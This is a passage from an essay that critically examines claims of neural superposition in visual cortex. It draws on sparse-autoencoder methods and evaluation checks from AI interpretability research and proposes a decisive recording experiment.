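The third step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. But features can become much easier to interpret without explaining the brain any better. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, which the preprint cites, sparse coding of word vectors raised the score on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%, but the sparse vectors predicted fMRI responses only about as well as the dense ones.

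### More features than units, without superposition

The flat version of the toy population, which has no *ab* term, has two features with perpendicular directions. One can also describe it with four features, one for each condition, where exactly one is present at a time. These four directions lie in the same plane, and opposite corners have a cosine of −1, so the directions overlap. A sparse decoder still recovers each feature perfectly. This second description has four features in three units and meets the definition of superposition.

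As with the full toy population, an SAE would learn one latent per condition, because that description has a lower sparsity penalty. Asking people to interpret the latents wouldn't reveal the problem, because if *a* is colour and *b* is shape, "red circle" is as easy to understand as "red".

The answer also depends on how superposition is defined. The published abstract refers to more concepts than neurons, but the preprint's formal definition requires only a linear code in which some directions aren't perpendicular. By that definition, the tilted population from the discussion of demixed PCA is in superposition, even though it has only two features in three units. Overlapping directions are easy to find, but they don't show that a brain area represents more features than it has neurons.

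Nonlinear mixed selectivity makes the number of features even less certain, because y = Az has no term for the product of two features. The toy population fits the equation only if *ab* counts as a feature of its own, which turns two variables into three features. Ten two-valued variables can yield as many as 1,023 features this way. An area with 500 neurons could then have far fewer features than neurons or about twice as many, depending on whether interactions count as features.

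Brains need to represent some combinations of features. In a purely additive code, a blue triangle next to a red square produces the same activity as a red triangle next to a blue square. The preprint lists this "binding problem" among its open questions. One solution is to give each combination of colour and shape its own feature, which for ten colours and ten shapes adds 100 features to the first 20. Because the total depends on whether combinations are counted, researchers who claim superposition need to have fixed their list of features before counting.

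### Small samples of a large population

The recovery condition seems easy to meet. For 10,000 features with 20 active at a time, it gives

20 · ln(10,000 / 20) = 20 · ln 500 ≈ 124 units

The formula omits a constant that could raise this number to a few hundred. Klindt's group had already clustered recordings from 449 sites in its 2023 study. But the formula assumes noiseless activity and known feature directions, and it applies to the recorded units, not the whole area.

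Recording only some of the neurons can make a code without superposition look superposed. In the full toy population, the directions for *a*, *b* and *ab* are perpendicular. A recording of only units 1 and 2 has three directions in two dimensions, and the cosine between the directions for *b* and *ab* is −0.8.

Perpendicular feature directions can appear to overlap when only some of an area's neurons are recorded. Suppose an area has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 features, whose perpendicular directions are spread over all the neurons. In a random sample of 400 neurons, the cosine between two feature directions is typically about 0.05 in magnitude. It would be about the same if the area had 100,000 features. Sparse coding could in principle recover all 10,000 features of the first area from the 400 neurons, even though that area has no superposition. Successful recovery from a sample would therefore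 be good evidence that the features are sparse, but not that they outnumber the area's neurons.

### Noise and a thousand pictures

Noise is a greater problem for a large dictionary than for a decoder that reads one variable. A signal of 3.3 standard deviations is enough to read *a* from the toy population almost perfectly. But with 10,000 candidate features, noise alone will produce about five readings at least that strong, and the strongest will be nearly four standard deviations. A decoder that has to find the 20 present features will confuse some of them with absent ones. Showing each picture four times halves the noise but leaves time for only a quarter as many pictures.

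A thousand pictures are too few to identify 10,000 features. If each picture contains 20 of the features, the average feature appears in only two pictures. A dictionary with 10,000 latents could give each picture its own latent instead of learning the features, with the latent's direction equal to the recorded response to that picture. It would then reconstruct the data perfectly, including the noise, with one active latent per picture. It could do the same with random numbers, so sparsity and reconstruction are informative only on pictures that the researcher left out of training.

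Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionaries are unique under certain conditions, but the proofs assume a lot of data. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such theorem to SAEs. For d features with k active at a time, k · C(d, k)² suitable samples are enough, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. That is 940,800 samples for 16 features with three active, and more than 10¹²⁰ for 10,000 features with 20 active.

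These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In the 16-feature case, Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on only 50,000 artificial samples, and the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was 0.97. But the samples had no noise, and the researchers set the SAE to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. A thousand noisy responses fall far short of both the guarantee's requirements and the conditions of this experiment.

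### Neurons that carry two features

The smallest example of superposition is a unit whose activity is one sparse feature minus another. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that many neurons in visual cortex behave somewhat like this. These neurons fire at a moderate rate when the animal looks at a grey screen. One kind of image raises the rate, and a different, equally specific kind lowers it.

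The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 394 in V4, a mid-level visual area, while monkeys looked at natural images. They trained digital twins of the neurons and kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the twins predicted well. They then ran 1.2 million images through the twins. The twins of 315 of these V1 neurons and 168 of these V4 neurons gave graded responses rather than staying near baseline for most images.

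For each graded neuron, the researchers compared the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses. The lowest-scoring images resembled one another about as much as the highest-scoring ones did. In V4, an image's similarity to these two sets explained 23% of the variance in the graded neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets. Both sets contributed, but most of the variance remained unexplained. The researchers found the same kind of selectivity in three mouse visual areas.

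Much of this evidence comes from the digital twins' predictions. In the recordings, graded neurons also tended to fire below baseline when the animals saw the test image with the lowest predicted response. But the test sets contained only 75 images for V1 and 150 for V4, and the most extreme images came from a much larger set that the animals never saw.

Karantzas and colleagues suggest that using both excitation and suppression lets a population encode the same number of features with fewer neurons. That may be right, but a neuron with two features isn't evidence of superposition in the population, as the earlier example of two neurons with rotated axes showed. The images that suppressed one neuron often excited others, so a suppressing feature could well have its own direction.

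Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit should represent a single feature if there are exactly as many units as features, activity can't be negative, and the network keeps activity as low as possible. The finding of a raised baseline and two features per neuron conflicts with this theorem, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in visual cortex. Features may outnumber neurons, which would favour superposition. But features may also take negative values, and in Zhou and Klindt's simulations that alone substantially disrupted the match between units and features.

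### Dictionaries that allow only positive values

Dual-feature neurons are a problem for non-negative factorization, the method behind Sparse Component Alignment. Its components can only add activity, so a feature that suppresses a neuron can appear only as a weaker response from some other component. An SAE's latents can't be negative either, but its directions can have negative weights. If its offset is near the baseline rate, it can use one latent for the exciting feature and another, pointing the opposite way, for the suppressing one.

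An evaluation can still miss the suppressing feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial network with 32 features and eight units. The network represented 22 of the features well, some of them in opposite pairs along a single axis. In the better SAE, each of the 22 had a closely matching latent by the usual measure, which ignores the sign of the cosine. But for two features, the matching latent pointed the opposite way. It responded to the other member of the pair and was silent in all 500 samples that contained the feature it supposedly matched.

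Bal tested only the best-matching latent for each feature, so another latent may have responded to the two features that seemed to be missing. Even so, researchers working with recordings should keep the sign when they match directions and check which images drive each neuron below baseline.

### Checks that neuroscientists could borrow

Interpretability researchers have developed several checks for SAEs, partly because good scores proved easy to get. In experiments, SAEs with almost random directions scored close to trained ones, which is a reason to include them as a control. For recordings, a researcher could also fit the dictionary to artificial responses that have the same covariance as the real ones but no sparse features. Firing rates can't be negative, so the artificial responses should also match each neuron's distribution of rates. If the real data don't give better reconstruction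 on new images or more interpretable latents than the artificial data, the dictionary has revealed little beyond the covariance.

A second check is whether separate training runs find the same features. Song and colleagues cite work in which standard SAEs with different random starting values shared as few as 30% of their features. To measure agreement themselves, they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaged the cosines between the paired directions. The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activity.

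In a small recording, the score has to be compared with chance. If two dictionaries each contain 10,000 random directions over 50 neurons, the closest match in one for a direction in the other will typically have a cosine of about 0.53. High agreement also doesn't rule out an error shared by every run. In the flat toy population, SAEs could agree perfectly on the four conditions and still miss *a* and *b*.

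Zhou and Klindt predicted that a neuron with a single, clear meaning in one system should have a close counterpart in another. This held in all 12 comparisons among four image models. When they compared the inferior temporal cortex between two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons, the correlations were positive but small (0.16 and 0.14), and neither was significant. Even a strong result would have supported the idea that each neuron represents one feature, rather than superposition.

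A researcher who tests thousands of latents will find some that correlate with a stimulus by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with knockoffs, artificial variables that have the same correlations as the latents but no link to the label once the latents are known. A regression predicts the label from both the latents and the knockoffs. A latent with no link of its own to the label should contribute more to the prediction than its knockoff as often as it contributes less. The number of knockoffs that clearly outperform their latents therefore gives an estimate of how many latents clearly outperform their knockoffs by chance.

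Enkhbayar applied the method to 512 latents from a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. It selected 129 latents, of which no more than about 13 should be false on average. That limit is guaranteed only if the knockoffs match the true distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar built them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits sparse latents poorly. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 383 latents carry no relevant signal, but the test may have missed weak effects. The method needs more samples than latents, so 1,000 pictures would limit it to a few hundred latents. The method tests whether a latent is related to a label, not whether the dictionary divided the activity correctly.

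Causal tests are harder to apply to neuroscience. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activity to an explanation of the network's computation, and the higher levels require interventions. Neuroscientists can seldom change activity along a chosen direction, but the simplest part of Bal's test doesn't require this. They can present a feature in new stimuli and check whether its supposed latent becomes active.

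### The challenge from artificial neurons

Interpretability researchers once assumed that artificial networks use superposition, which made it seem more plausible that brains do too. Work on single neurons in late 2026 weakens this reason for believing it. Cammarata argues that the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of flaws in its architecture, and that weak tools made the problem worse. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data.

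If Cammarata is right, inferring superposition from clearer features fails even in InceptionV1, the network that made the inference popular. A dictionary might well have found clearer directions than the network's neurons, but superposition would not have been the reason. The same could be true of visual cortex, where clusters of responses are easier to interpret than single neurons. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a result about artificial architectures can't show how cortex is organised.

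Shone and Dunlap judge language-model neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. They find that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact usually depends on many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Some of what looked like mixed coding may therefore be neurons with related meanings each contributing part of a fact.

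Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

The finding that a model can do without 92% of its neuron activations on each pass came from one Qwen model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of any one prediction therefore has to cover more neurons in a larger model. This is an objection to the idea that these models are simple, but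 it isn't evidence that their neurons mix unrelated features.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the work but points out that safety researchers need to explain behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear role on ordinary text may have another on unusual text. Neuroscientists have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can test a neuron on only a few thousand images.

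*Sparse Transformer* (2026) directly compares a model that lets only its most active neurons fire with an ordinary model that has the same loss. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to sort texts that activated the neuron from texts that didn't. Accuracy was 87% for the sparse model, a relative improvement of 43%, which implies about 61% for the ordinary one. Chance is 50%, so the descriptions of the ordinary neurons predicted their activity only slightly better than chance. This doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap, since a neuron can respond to a confusing range of texts and still add one clear concept to the output.

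Cortical neurons are hard to judge by their output, because each neuron's effect depends on its synapses with thousands of other cells. Neuroscientists mostly judge neurons by the stimuli that drive them, and artificial neurons look most mixed when judged this way.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test requires researchers to record every neuron in a population and to fix in advance a list of features that outnumber those neurons. No area of primate cortex is small enough to record completely, but a small relay between two brain regions might be. Suppose the relay has 100 output neurons, and the researchers choose 300 visual patterns that can appear in any combination.

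The researchers would first show each pattern alone, many times, to measure its direction. With only 100 neurons, the 300 directions must overlap. But overlap alone wouldn't establish superposition, because the patterns might differ in only ten underlying variables. The researchers would also show new mixtures of three patterns and test whether a sparse decoder, built only from the single-pattern responses, could identify all three. The recovery condition gives 3 · ln 100, or about 14 neurons, so using 100 leaves a margin for the constant omitted from this estimate and for some noise.

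| Explanation | Response to a mixture | Naming the three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Sum of the single responses | Succeeds, then fails as patterns are added |
| Ten underlying variables | Sum of the single responses | Fails, because many mixtures have the same sum |
| Nonlinear mixing | Differs from the sum in a repeatable way | Fails unless the dictionary includes combinations |

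Mixtures would also reveal the false features in the flat toy population. The responses to either pair of opposite corners sum to zero, so no decoder could tell which pair was present. With 30 patterns present at once, the recovery condition requires 69 units before the constant factor is included, so a superposed code should begin to fail at that number of patterns.

Success would show that the relay carries more recoverable features than it has neurons. To find out whether the animal uses this code, the researchers could train it to report one pattern among others. If it uses superposition, the animal should make more errors when the other patterns' directions overlap with the target's, even if those patterns look no more like the target. If the researchers could stimulate the neurons in the combination that represents the target, the animal should report seeing the target when it isn't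 there.
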